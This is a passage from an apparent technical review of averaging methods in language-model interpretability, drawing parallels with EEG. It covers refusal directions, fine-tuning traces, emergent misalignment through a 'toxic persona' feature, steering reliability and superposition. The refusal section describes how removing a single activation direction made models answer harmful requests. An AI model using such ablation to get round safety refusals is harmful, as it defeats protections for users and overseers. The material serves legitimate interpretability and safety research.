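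However, conclusions drawn from a stable vector were not always stable. One popular score measures the share of inputs for which moving along the vector would raise the model's confidence in a given answer. In most of the paper's experiments, the variance of this score stopped falling as $N$ grew. The paper attributes this to inputs for which the effect is close to zero, since a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign.

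### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal cause of refusal in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and took the difference between the two sets' mean residual stream activations. They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the instruction and the model's answer, which gave many candidate vectors per model. To choose one, they used each candidate to intervene on the model while it processed 32 more instructions of each kind.

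They then tested the chosen vector in two ways on new instructions. First, they subtracted every activation's component along the vector, so the models could no longer represent anything in that direction. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but now answered many of them. Second, they added the vector at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

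Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a test of general knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Its accuracy fell further on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 61.8% to 59.5%.

These tests show that the average picked out something the models use, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and note that the direction might stand for harm or danger instead of refusal. Their contrast couldn't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the models refused almost every harmful instruction and almost no harmless one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises later experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal after it. A model that has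 been tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful.

The refusal direction is also not unique. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until adding it made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Removing these directions lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 40% less than removing the difference of means did. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 56.7%, compared with 52.8% for the difference of means. The average seems to have picked up something besides refusal, as expected from the algebra.

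Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors, with no negative weights. Cones with up to five basis vectors worked in every model they tested, though less reliably in small ones. The basis vectors were at right angles to each other, but this did not make them independent. Removing a direction at right angles to the difference of means still weakened the difference of means in later layers, because those layers compute new activations from what remains. The researchers therefore searched for directions whose removal leaves the others unchanged at every layer, and found several that affected refusal. All of their searches used example answers produced by adding or removing the difference of means, so the directions they found may have more in common than directions found without those examples.

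In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used only differences of means but computed eleven of them, one for each set of prompts. Some sets called for a refusal on safety grounds. Others were unanswerable because they left out information or asked for something the model cannot do. Pairs of the eleven directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Each direction came from only 32 prompts per condition, so sampling noise would lower these similarities, but the directions also clustered by type of refusal, which noise would not produce.

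Adding any of the eleven vectors to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92% of all prompts, including harmless ones. Only the wording of the refusals differed. The effects of removing the directions differed much more. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after one direction was removed. The last column is for a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets.

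| Model | Median of the eleven | Best of the eleven | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 6.5 | 73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3 | 14.1 | 81.1 |

The algebra suggests why mixing helps. Suppose each of the eleven directions is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to each other. Any two directions would have a cosine of 0.5, close to what Joad and colleagues measured. Averaging keeps the shared part at full length, while the individual parts mostly average out. Removing one of the eleven directions would leave 71% of the shared part's length, while removing their average would leave only 29%. This may also explain why the single direction of Arditi and colleagues worked so well, since their harmful instructions came from four datasets.

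### Traces of fine-tuning

A difference of means can also compare two models on the same texts. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* whether someone without access to that dataset could find out what it was about.

They studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. They ran the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to these subjects, through each model and its original. At the middle layer, they subtracted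 the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the texts, separately for each of the first five token positions.

To interpret the resulting vectors, they first inserted each one into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and checked which words it produced. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top twenty words were related to the fine-tuning subject. They also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model responded with "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

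The researchers tested whether these readings were informative by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that had fifty prompts but no readings. The agent with the readings gave a correct, more detailed description for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

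The average works here because every text appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its content cancels except where fine-tuning changed how the model processes it. Averaging then leaves mainly the changes common to all 10,000 texts.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the models use this constant shift. In three fine-tuned models, they replaced the component of the activations along the average difference with the component from the original model, which made the models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. As a control, they did the same along differences between activations at random pairs of tokens, which had almost no effect. On ordinary text, replacing the component along the average difference improved the predictions of two of the models. They conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting, because all the fine-tuning texts share a subject and a model can lower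 its training error by always representing that subject.

This limits how far the result extends. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject, though some of the models also learned the false facts less well. Chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models, which safety researchers often use as stand-ins for models that went wrong in ordinary training, may be unrealistically easy to read. The method would be a poor way to audit a commercial chatbot, whose training covers many subjects.

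### Misaligned personas

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start to recommend crimes or praise the enslavement of humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

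They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. These directions serve as estimates of the model's features. In the algebra above, a difference of means lumps all the changes $\Delta_j$ into one vector, and a sparse autoencoder estimates them one by one. (*Disentangling Steering Vectors* uses one to take such vectors apart.)

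The dictionary had 2.1 million features. The researchers tested GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, on 44 prompts that tend to expose misaligned behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, and kept the top 1,000. Then they added each remaining feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether the model gave misaligned answers, and selected the ten with the strongest effects.

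The most effective feature was tenth in the original ranking. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training data, and that training on bad advice, which these characters would give, strengthens the feature and so brings out the rest of their behaviour.

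The average activation of this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study, and could do so even when measured on one prompt. With 5% bad examples in the fine-tuning data, the feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that elicited it, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. When they measured activations on the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. But they still needed a test for the known behaviour to pick out these features by their effects.

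A replication shows how much depends on that second step. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used four open models and a better contrast, comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject so that features for medicine or law would cancel. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to misalignment. Many tracked the structure of a conversation or particular tokens. The researchers read descriptions of the features and chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant. A fifth of these caused misalignment when added.

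The size of a feature's increase did not predict its effect, which also depends on how strongly later layers respond to the feature. $\Delta_j$ does not measure that response. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also added 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. These produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls such a control mandatory because, in superposition, adding almost any direction also activates others that overlap with it.

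### Shift, contrast and test

In all three cases, the change was consistent across inputs. Refusal is a similar response to many different requests, the fine-tuned models represented the subject of their fine-tuning even on unrelated text, and one prompt was enough to reveal the toxic persona. The average difference was weaker when the fine-tuning data was more varied.

Some of these contrasts were better controlled than others. Comparing two models on identical texts removes the effect of the texts, and adding a benignly fine-tuned model also removes the effect of the subject matter. The refusal studies had to compare different requests, so the meaning of their direction stayed unclear for longer. Probes for deception can have the same weakness if the dishonest examples differ from the honest ones in other ways too.

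Averaging gave Arditi and colleagues a candidate vector for every layer and token position, and it gave Wang and colleagues a thousand candidate features. Both teams then used interventions to determine which candidates mattered. Even a vector that passes such a test may work only on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines why some vectors fail on many individual inputs.

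## What cancels when inputs produce different responses?

Averaging recovered refusal and the traces of fine-tuning because the activations changed in a similar way on every input. But a response can occur on every input and still be missing from the average. The simplest example comes from EEG.

### Evoked and induced activity

*Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States* (Zhou, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a sound that strengthens the brain's 40-hertz oscillation between 200 and 400 milliseconds. The oscillation may be at a peak at the start of this period on one trial and at a trough on another. At any given millisecond, the voltage is positive on some trials and negative on others, so the ERP, which is an average across trials, stays flat even though the oscillation grew on every trial. Neuroscientists call activity "evoked" if its peaks and troughs fall at the same moments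 on each trial, and "induced" if the event changes the strength of the oscillation but not its timing.

To detect induced activity, researchers measure the oscillation on each trial before they average. A wavelet transform, which compares the recording with a short wave of a chosen frequency, gives a two-number vector for each moment of each trial. The vector's length is the strength of the oscillation, and its direction is the phase, or point in the cycle. Suppose four trials give (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The average vector is (0, 0), but the squared length, or power, is 1 on every trial, so the average power is also 1.

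For any $N$ vectors $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the average power splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 = \|\bar{x}\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2$$

The left side is the total power. The first term on the right is the evoked power, which is the power of the average, and the second is the variance around the average. *Frontal Theta Oscillations in Perceptual Decision-Making Reflect Cognitive Control and Confidence* subtracts evoked power from total power to get induced power. Induced power therefore includes everything that varies between trials, not just phase. Two trials with vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have the same phase, but their total power is 5 and their evoked power is 4, which leaves an induced power of 1.

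To measure phase alone, researchers scale each trial's vector to length 1 and then take the length of the average vector. *Neural response to repeated auditory stimuli* gives the formula for this inter-trial phase coherence, which is 1 when every trial has the same phase and 0 when the phases cancel completely. Zhou and colleagues point out that coherence and power measure different things, and that a stimulus can raise either without the other.

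### The length of an average

The same calculation works for activation vectors, which have thousands of dimensions instead of two. Suppose a researcher has $N$ matched pairs of inputs and subtracts the activations within each pair. Scale each difference to length 1 and call it $u_i$. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between two different $u_i$, a measure of their directional agreement. The squared length of their mean $m$ is

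$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j u_i \cdot u_j = \frac{N + N(N-1)c}{N^2} = c + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

because $N$ of the products pair a vector with itself and equal 1, while the other $N(N-1)$ average $c$.

With 100 pairs, the mean has a length of about 0.22 when $c = 0.04$ and about 0.80 when $c = 0.64$. Every difference has a length of 1 in both cases, but someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that the model responds almost four times as strongly in the second. The mean keeps 5% of the total power in the first case and 64% in the second. More examples would not restore the rest, because the mean's length approaches $\sqrt{c}$ as $N$ grows, and $\sqrt{c}$ is 0.2 in the first case.

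Responses can mostly cancel in an average even when none of them point in opposite directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, and the mean of $N$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors has length $1/\sqrt{N}$.

That remainder also makes small samples look more consistent than they are. If $c$ is zero, the mean of 100 unit vectors typically has a length of about 0.10, but the mean of ten has a length of about 0.32. Phase measurements have the same bias, and the correction is to solve the formula for $c$:

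$$c = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\|m\|^2 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

*Movement-related coupling of human subthalamic nucleus spikes to cortical gamma* uses this expression, which it calls pairwise phase consistency, to measure how closely cells deep in the brain fire in step with the cortex. *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous spiking activity* computes the same quantity directly, by averaging the dot products of all pairs of phase vectors.

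### A code whose averages are identical

Averages can lose a distinction entirely, even when the network represents it perfectly. For example, a chatbot might track whether it is replying in the user's language. Unit 1 is 1 if the user writes in English and −1 if the user writes in French. Unit 2 is 1 if the reply is in English and −1 if it is in French.

| User | Reply | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
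| English | English | 1 | 1 |
| French | French | −1 | −1 |
| **Mean when the languages match** | | **0** | **0** |
| English | French | 1 | −1 |
| French | English | −1 | 1 |
| **Mean when they differ** | | **0** | **0** |

The difference of means is zero, so it does not show the mismatch. A linear probe would do little better. The languages differ when exactly one of the two is French, which is an exclusive-or relation, so no straight line separates the two groups. The best line gets three of the four cases right.

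The next layer could still easily use the information. Many MLP neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one such neuron receives the sum of the two units and another receives the negative of that sum, their outputs add up to 2 when the languages match and 0 when they differ. A difference of means computed on those neurons would reveal the distinction. A researcher could also find it in the original layer by multiplying the two units before averaging, which gives 1 for matches and −1 for mismatches. Averaging power instead of voltage avoids cancellation in the same way.

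The example also shows why adding one fixed vector can fail to change behaviour. To represent a French reply to an English speaker, the activation has to move from (1, 1) to (1, −1), a shift of (0, −2). An English reply to a French speaker needs a shift of (0, 2). The two shifts average to zero, and any vector that helps with one input makes the result worse for the other.

### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

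A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Early studies mostly reported the average effect of such vectors. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs instead.

They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of which test a trait or attitude, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals or prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They made two versions of each training question, one followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and one by the answer that does not. They subtracted the activation at the second version's answer token from the activation at the first's, and averaged these differences to get the steering vector. They then added multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, while the model answered new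 questions, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers before conversion to probabilities. They called the slope of this gap against the multiplier "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

Every dataset contained some inputs with negative slopes. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, steering towards accepting changes to neutral goals worked fairly consistently. For several behaviours with weak average effects, including the preference for immediate rewards, the inputs formed two clusters, sometimes one on each side of zero. In many of these datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, so the weak average effect described few of them.

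Part of the reason was how the answers were labelled, which had nothing to do with the behaviours. The matching answer was sometimes (A) and sometimes (B), and in some datasets it could be "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues balanced these labels in the training data, but the vectors still worked better for some labels than for others. Vectors for accepting goal changes worked better when the matching answer was (B), while those for a dataset on self-awareness worked better when it was (A). The labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Balancing should cancel any constant part of the vector that favours (A), so either the label parts were unequal and did not fully cancel, or later layers respond differently to the same vector depending on the label.

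### Directional agreement and reliable steering

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training activations can predict which behaviours will steer badly. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, each with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions. On average, the vectors widened the score gap in the intended direction by 1.30, but they pushed 33.2% of test inputs the wrong way. For the six most steerable behaviours, the figures were 2.74 and 17.5%. Across all datasets and ways of writing the training prompts, the share of inputs pushed the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50%.

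They then measured the cosine similarity between each training difference and the steering vector, and sorted the datasets into groups of six by how well the datasets could be steered. The second column of the table gives the averages they found. The other two columns follow from the formula for the length of the mean, assuming that all differences in a dataset have the same length. The average cosine then equals the length of the steering vector divided by the length of a single difference.

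| Steerability rank | Average cosine with the steering vector | Length of a single difference, relative to the vector | Share of power kept by the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 23% |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 18% |
| 13–18 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 12% |
| 19–24 | 0.29 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 31–36 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 4% |

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, measured the lengths directly. Single differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, close to what the formula predicts. The single differences had similar lengths across datasets, but the lengths of their means varied widely. So when a steering vector was weak, the model's activations usually did differ between the two answers, but in directions that varied from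 question to question.

Among the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way inputs, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. The thesis also tabulates a closely related measure, the cosine between a vector computed from ten pairs and one computed from 500. These values have a rank correlation of about 0.74 with steerability. There are clear exceptions, such as the dataset ranked 32nd, which scored 0.90, as high as the most steerable datasets.

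The correlation between agreement and effect size is partly a result of the method. Braun and colleagues added each mean at its original length, so a dataset with low agreement also got a shorter vector and a weaker push. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would have separated the effect of direction from that of length. The correlation between agreement and the share of inputs pushed the wrong way is better evidence that direction matters, since a weak push in the right direction should still produce an effect with the right sign.

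### What low agreement can mean

Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well, but the answer labels could also lower the cosine between each training difference and the average. Suppose each difference is the sum of a behaviour part of length 1, identical in every pair, and a label part of length 2 at right angles to it. The label part points one way when the matching answer is (A) and the opposite way when it is (B). Each difference then has a length of $\sqrt{5}$. If the labels are balanced, averaging cancels the label parts, as the researcher wants, and leaves a vector of length 1. Every difference has a cosine of about 0.45 with this average, close to the value for Braun's most steerable group, even though the behaviour has a perfectly consistent direction.

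When the behaviour part is much weaker, the label part may dominate what remains. In the dataset ranked 34th, the vectors from ten pairs had an average cosine of 0.19 with the vector from 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.65. Many of the small-sample vectors must therefore have pointed almost the opposite way. This would hardly ever happen if the differences were scattered over thousands of directions. The differences must lie largely along one axis, some pointing each way, and the full steering vector must lie near that axis too. The answer label is the obvious candidate for the axis, though Braun did not test this. A vector along a label axis would favour (A) on every question, helping where (A) was the matching answer and hurting where (B) was. That would produce the two clusters that Tan and colleagues observed.

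High agreement can also be misleading. In another set of experiments, Braun and colleagues left out the answer and put an instruction before each question. For example, one prompt told the model to answer as someone who loves music, and its partner as someone with no interest in it. All the pairs for a behaviour contained the same two instructions, so their differences were almost identical. Vectors from ten pairs had cosines of 0.96 to 1.00 with the full vector in all 36 datasets. Yet these vectors pushed 29.2% of inputs the wrong way, only slightly fewer than before, and their average effect fell from 1.30 to 0.91. Agreement shows that the training examples have something in common, which may be only the wording of an instruction.

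The researchers tried seven kinds of training prompt. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 and as high as 0.86. Still, datasets that steered well with one kind of prompt tended to steer well with the others, and for many pairs of prompt types the correlation across datasets exceeded 0.8. Correlations across individual inputs varied much more, and some were negative. So the kind of prompt had little effect on which behaviours were hard to steer, but it did affect which questions steering failed on.

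Braun and colleagues take the consistency across datasets as evidence that the problem lies in how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training prompts cannot fix it. But poor test questions would also make the same datasets difficult for every vector. Tan and colleagues raise this possibility, and found that steerability depended more on the dataset than on which of two models they used. Braun and colleagues studied only one model and only multiple-choice questions, so it is still unclear how well directional agreement predicts steering in free conversation.

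### Is the information still there?

Braun's thesis also compared how well different directions separate the activations for matching and non-matching answers. Along the steering vector, the two groups were far apart for easily steered behaviours and overlapped heavily for the others. Linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread within each group, separated them without overlap even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This might suggest that the activations contained the information needed to distinguish the two groups, but the difference of means did not capture it.

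The comparison cannot establish this, because Braun fitted the discriminant to 1,000 activation vectors and then plotted the same vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels. The discriminant would need to be tested on new questions, and even then, success might only reflect the different answer tokens at which the researchers recorded the activations.

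### Several vectors instead of one

Later work averages over smaller, more similar groups to avoid cancellation. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) compares the average directions from five pairs of instructions for the same concept. Some pairs give directions that differ from the rest. Including them dilutes the overall direction, and steering with it makes the model's text incoherent before the text fully expresses the concept. Leaving those pairs out can help, but the benefit depends strongly on the model. The paper therefore recommends testing this step first, with about a dozen extra evaluations per concept.

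Other methods choose a different shift for each input. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) clusters the activations for each condition, matches clusters between the conditions, and blends the resulting shifts according to where a new activation lies. On language and vision tasks, it outperformed methods that use a single shift. *IDEEA* (2026) also matches clusters, separately for each attention head, and selects a direction for each token as the model runs. The premise is that one fixed direction can push too hard on some inputs and too little on others.

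In the bilingual chatbot, two clusters per condition would be enough. One shift would take (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the other (−1, −1) to (−1, 1). But (1, 1) is equally close to (−1, 1), so the algorithm could just as well match (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, −1). Both matchings turn agreement into mismatch, but the first changes the model's representation of its own reply, while the second changes its representation of the user's language. These changes could have quite different effects on what the model does next.

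Averages over smaller groups are also noisier, because each uses fewer examples. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* normally assumes that all clusters have the same spread. Letting each cluster have its own spread brought no improvement, possibly because there were too few examples to estimate it. A clustering algorithm may also group questions by topic or answer label rather than by the differences that matter for behaviour, leaving inputs that need opposite shifts in the same cluster.

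## What is lost when many units are added together?

An EEG electrode can miss strong brain activity even on a single trial, because the electric fields of different cells partly cancel before they reach the scalp. Averaging over a model's units can hide activity in much the same way.

### Why some brain activity never reaches the scalp

EEG mostly reflects currents at synapses, where cells receive signals, rather than the impulses cells send along their axons. According to *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*, an impulse lasts only about 2 milliseconds, so impulses from many cells seldom coincide.

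When a synapse lets current into a cell, the same amount flows out elsewhere. In a pyramidal cell, the main source of the EEG, a long dendrite separates the entry and exit points, so the cell acts like a tiny battery. *The functional significance of delta oscillations in cognitive processing* calls the result an open field. Pyramidal cells also stand side by side in the cortex, which gives them the common orientation needed to produce a measurable voltage.

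Cells whose dendrites spread in all directions produce almost no distant field, because their inward and outward currents cancel. Neuroscientists call this a closed field. The cells that link the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the cortex have roughly this shape, and *Molecular Mechanisms of REM Sleep* notes that they add little to the field even when they are highly synchronised. Cells in the striatum, another deep region, also have randomly oriented dendrites, so *Cortico-Striatal Cross-Frequency Coupling and Gamma Genesis Disruptions in Huntington's Disease* questions where the signals from striatal electrodes come from, since the field of the nearby cortex can reach those electrodes.

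Signals from pyramidal cells can cancel each other too, because the cortex is folded and cells on opposite walls of a fold point in opposite directions. *Divergent Cortical Generators of MEG and EEG during Human Sleep Spindles* cites simulations in which activating 1% of the cortex's current sources at once cancelled over 90% of the signal. *Detectability of cerebellar activity with magnetoencephalography and electroencephalography* reports simulations with randomly placed sources, in which fewer than ten sources were enough to cancel more than half of the signal and more than 10,000 left almost nothing. These last two results roughly fit the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule for averaging unrelated directions, which would leave about a third of the signal for ten sources and 1% for 10,000.

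### The mean over units is one direction

For a layer with $D$ units, the mean over units can be written as a dot product:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,(u \cdot a), \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

The vector $u$ has length 1 and is the same for every model and every question. Averaging over units therefore amounts to using a probe whose direction the researcher fixed before looking at any data.

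A feature with direction $f$ affects the mean only through the overlap $u \cdot f$. If $f$ is a random vector of length 1, the squares of its components along $D$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each square averages $1/D$. The typical overlap with any fixed direction is then $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. About half of all features lower the mean and half raise it, so features that appear together can cancel, as signals from cells on opposite walls of a fold can.

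Suppose a feature moves the activation by 10 along $f$, and every unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe along $f$ separates inputs with and without the feature by 10 standard deviations. The mean over units typically separates them by 10/64, or 0.16 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.54. A feature that raised most units slightly would show up clearly in the mean, but the feature a researcher cares about may not work that way.

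### Models that subtract the mean

A transformer rescales the residual stream before each attention block or MLP reads it. Many models use layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the units of that one vector, and the model learns $g_i$ and $b_i$ in training. Adding the same number to every unit raises $\mu$ by that number and leaves $\sigma$ alone, so the output does not change. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (13, 14, 10) both become (0.39, 0.98, −1.37) before the model applies $g$ and $b$.

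*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes the subtraction as a projection that removes the component along the all-ones vector. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that the learned $g$ and $b$ cannot restore this component, because $\mu$ changes from token to token while $g$ and $b$ are fixed. In a model of this kind, no later head or MLP receives the plain mean over the residual stream. The mean may still correlate with things they do receive, so it can serve as a detector without playing any part in the computation.

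GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia use LayerNorm, but the argument from LayerNorm does not cover many recent open models, which use RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the units but, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) notes, does not first subtract their mean. It turns the two example vectors into (1.04, 1.39, 0) and (1.04, 1.12, 0.80), so later layers can tell them apart. The Llama models use RMSNorm. So do Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, according to the model details in Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*.

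*In Machina N400* rescales activations using a median and range before averaging them, but its formula could mean either one median and range for the whole layer or a separate pair for each unit. If it uses one pair for the layer, the result is still a plain mean, which LayerNorm removes, but separate pairs would produce a weighted mean, which LayerNorm does not remove.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much there is to subtract. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and recorded the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector. The average angle was within 1.3 degrees of a right angle in six models and 101 degrees in GPT-2 XL. They conclude that the subtraction is redundant.

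For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the angle would be about 0.9 degrees. It was 1.7 degrees in GPT-J and 1.6 degrees in Pythia-6.9B, perhaps because nothing later in these models depends on the mean, so training does not constrain it. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B it was only 0.15 degrees. Later layers in these two models could use the mean, but the residual stream varied less along the all-ones vector, relative to its length, than it would along a random one.

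### Superposition in toy models and real ones

If a network represents features in superposition, keeping the units separate is not enough to separate the features. The best-known demonstration is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and the research that followed.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then restore the original. Each number stood for a feature and was zero on most inputs. The network multiplied the features by a matrix $W$ to get the shorter list, called the hidden vector. It then multiplied the hidden vector by the transpose of $W$, added a bias, and applied ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were rare enough, the trained networks stored more of them than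 the hidden vector had dimensions. Some pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along one dimension, and other features formed triangles or pentagons in a plane.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single hidden number:

$$h = s_1 - s_2$$

A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. If each occurs independently on 5% of inputs, this rule fails only on the 0.25% of inputs that have both, where $h$ is zero, as if neither were present. Reading $h$ with ReLUs recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature, and more if the features are rarer, while the best linear readout recovers 50% however rare they are. As with the bilingual chatbot, the next layer could use information that a linear probe recovers poorly and that an average over inputs loses, since the mean of $h$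 is zero.

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy models prove that superposition happens in some networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found some of the most direct evidence in real models. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and compared the vectors that the output layer uses to score tokens, in four model families with up to 70 billion parameters. More than 50,000 token vectors have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions. Their mean squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as it would be for nearly random directions. But these vectors belong to the output layer, so they are only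 indirect evidence about features such as harmfulness or deception in the residual stream.

In theoretical work on such storage, Shi and colleagues report that if one linear map has to read every feature to a fixed accuracy, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but almost with the square of the number active at once. A network can therefore store very many features, provided that few of them are active together.

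### Interference in reading one feature

Suppose an activation contains feature $i$ with strength $s_i$, along with $k$ other active features. Leaving aside the constant part of the activation, the dot product with direction $f_i$ is

$$f_i \cdot a = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. With random directions, each overlap has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/D$. If all the other features have strength 1, the variances of the $k$ terms add up to $k/D$, so the interference has a typical size of

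$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{D}}$$

For 50 other features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.11, compared with 1 for the feature itself.

The typical interference, about 0.11, is low enough that a researcher can tell whether one particular strong feature is present. But it is about as large as a feature with a strength of 0.1, and it causes false positives in large searches. If a researcher checks 100,000 features that are all absent, about 135 of them will give a reading above 0.33, three times the typical interference.

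Interference resembles noise, but more inputs do not necessarily reduce it, because the overlaps between directions are fixed. For the difference between two conditions, the reading is

$$f_i \cdot (\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B) = \Delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

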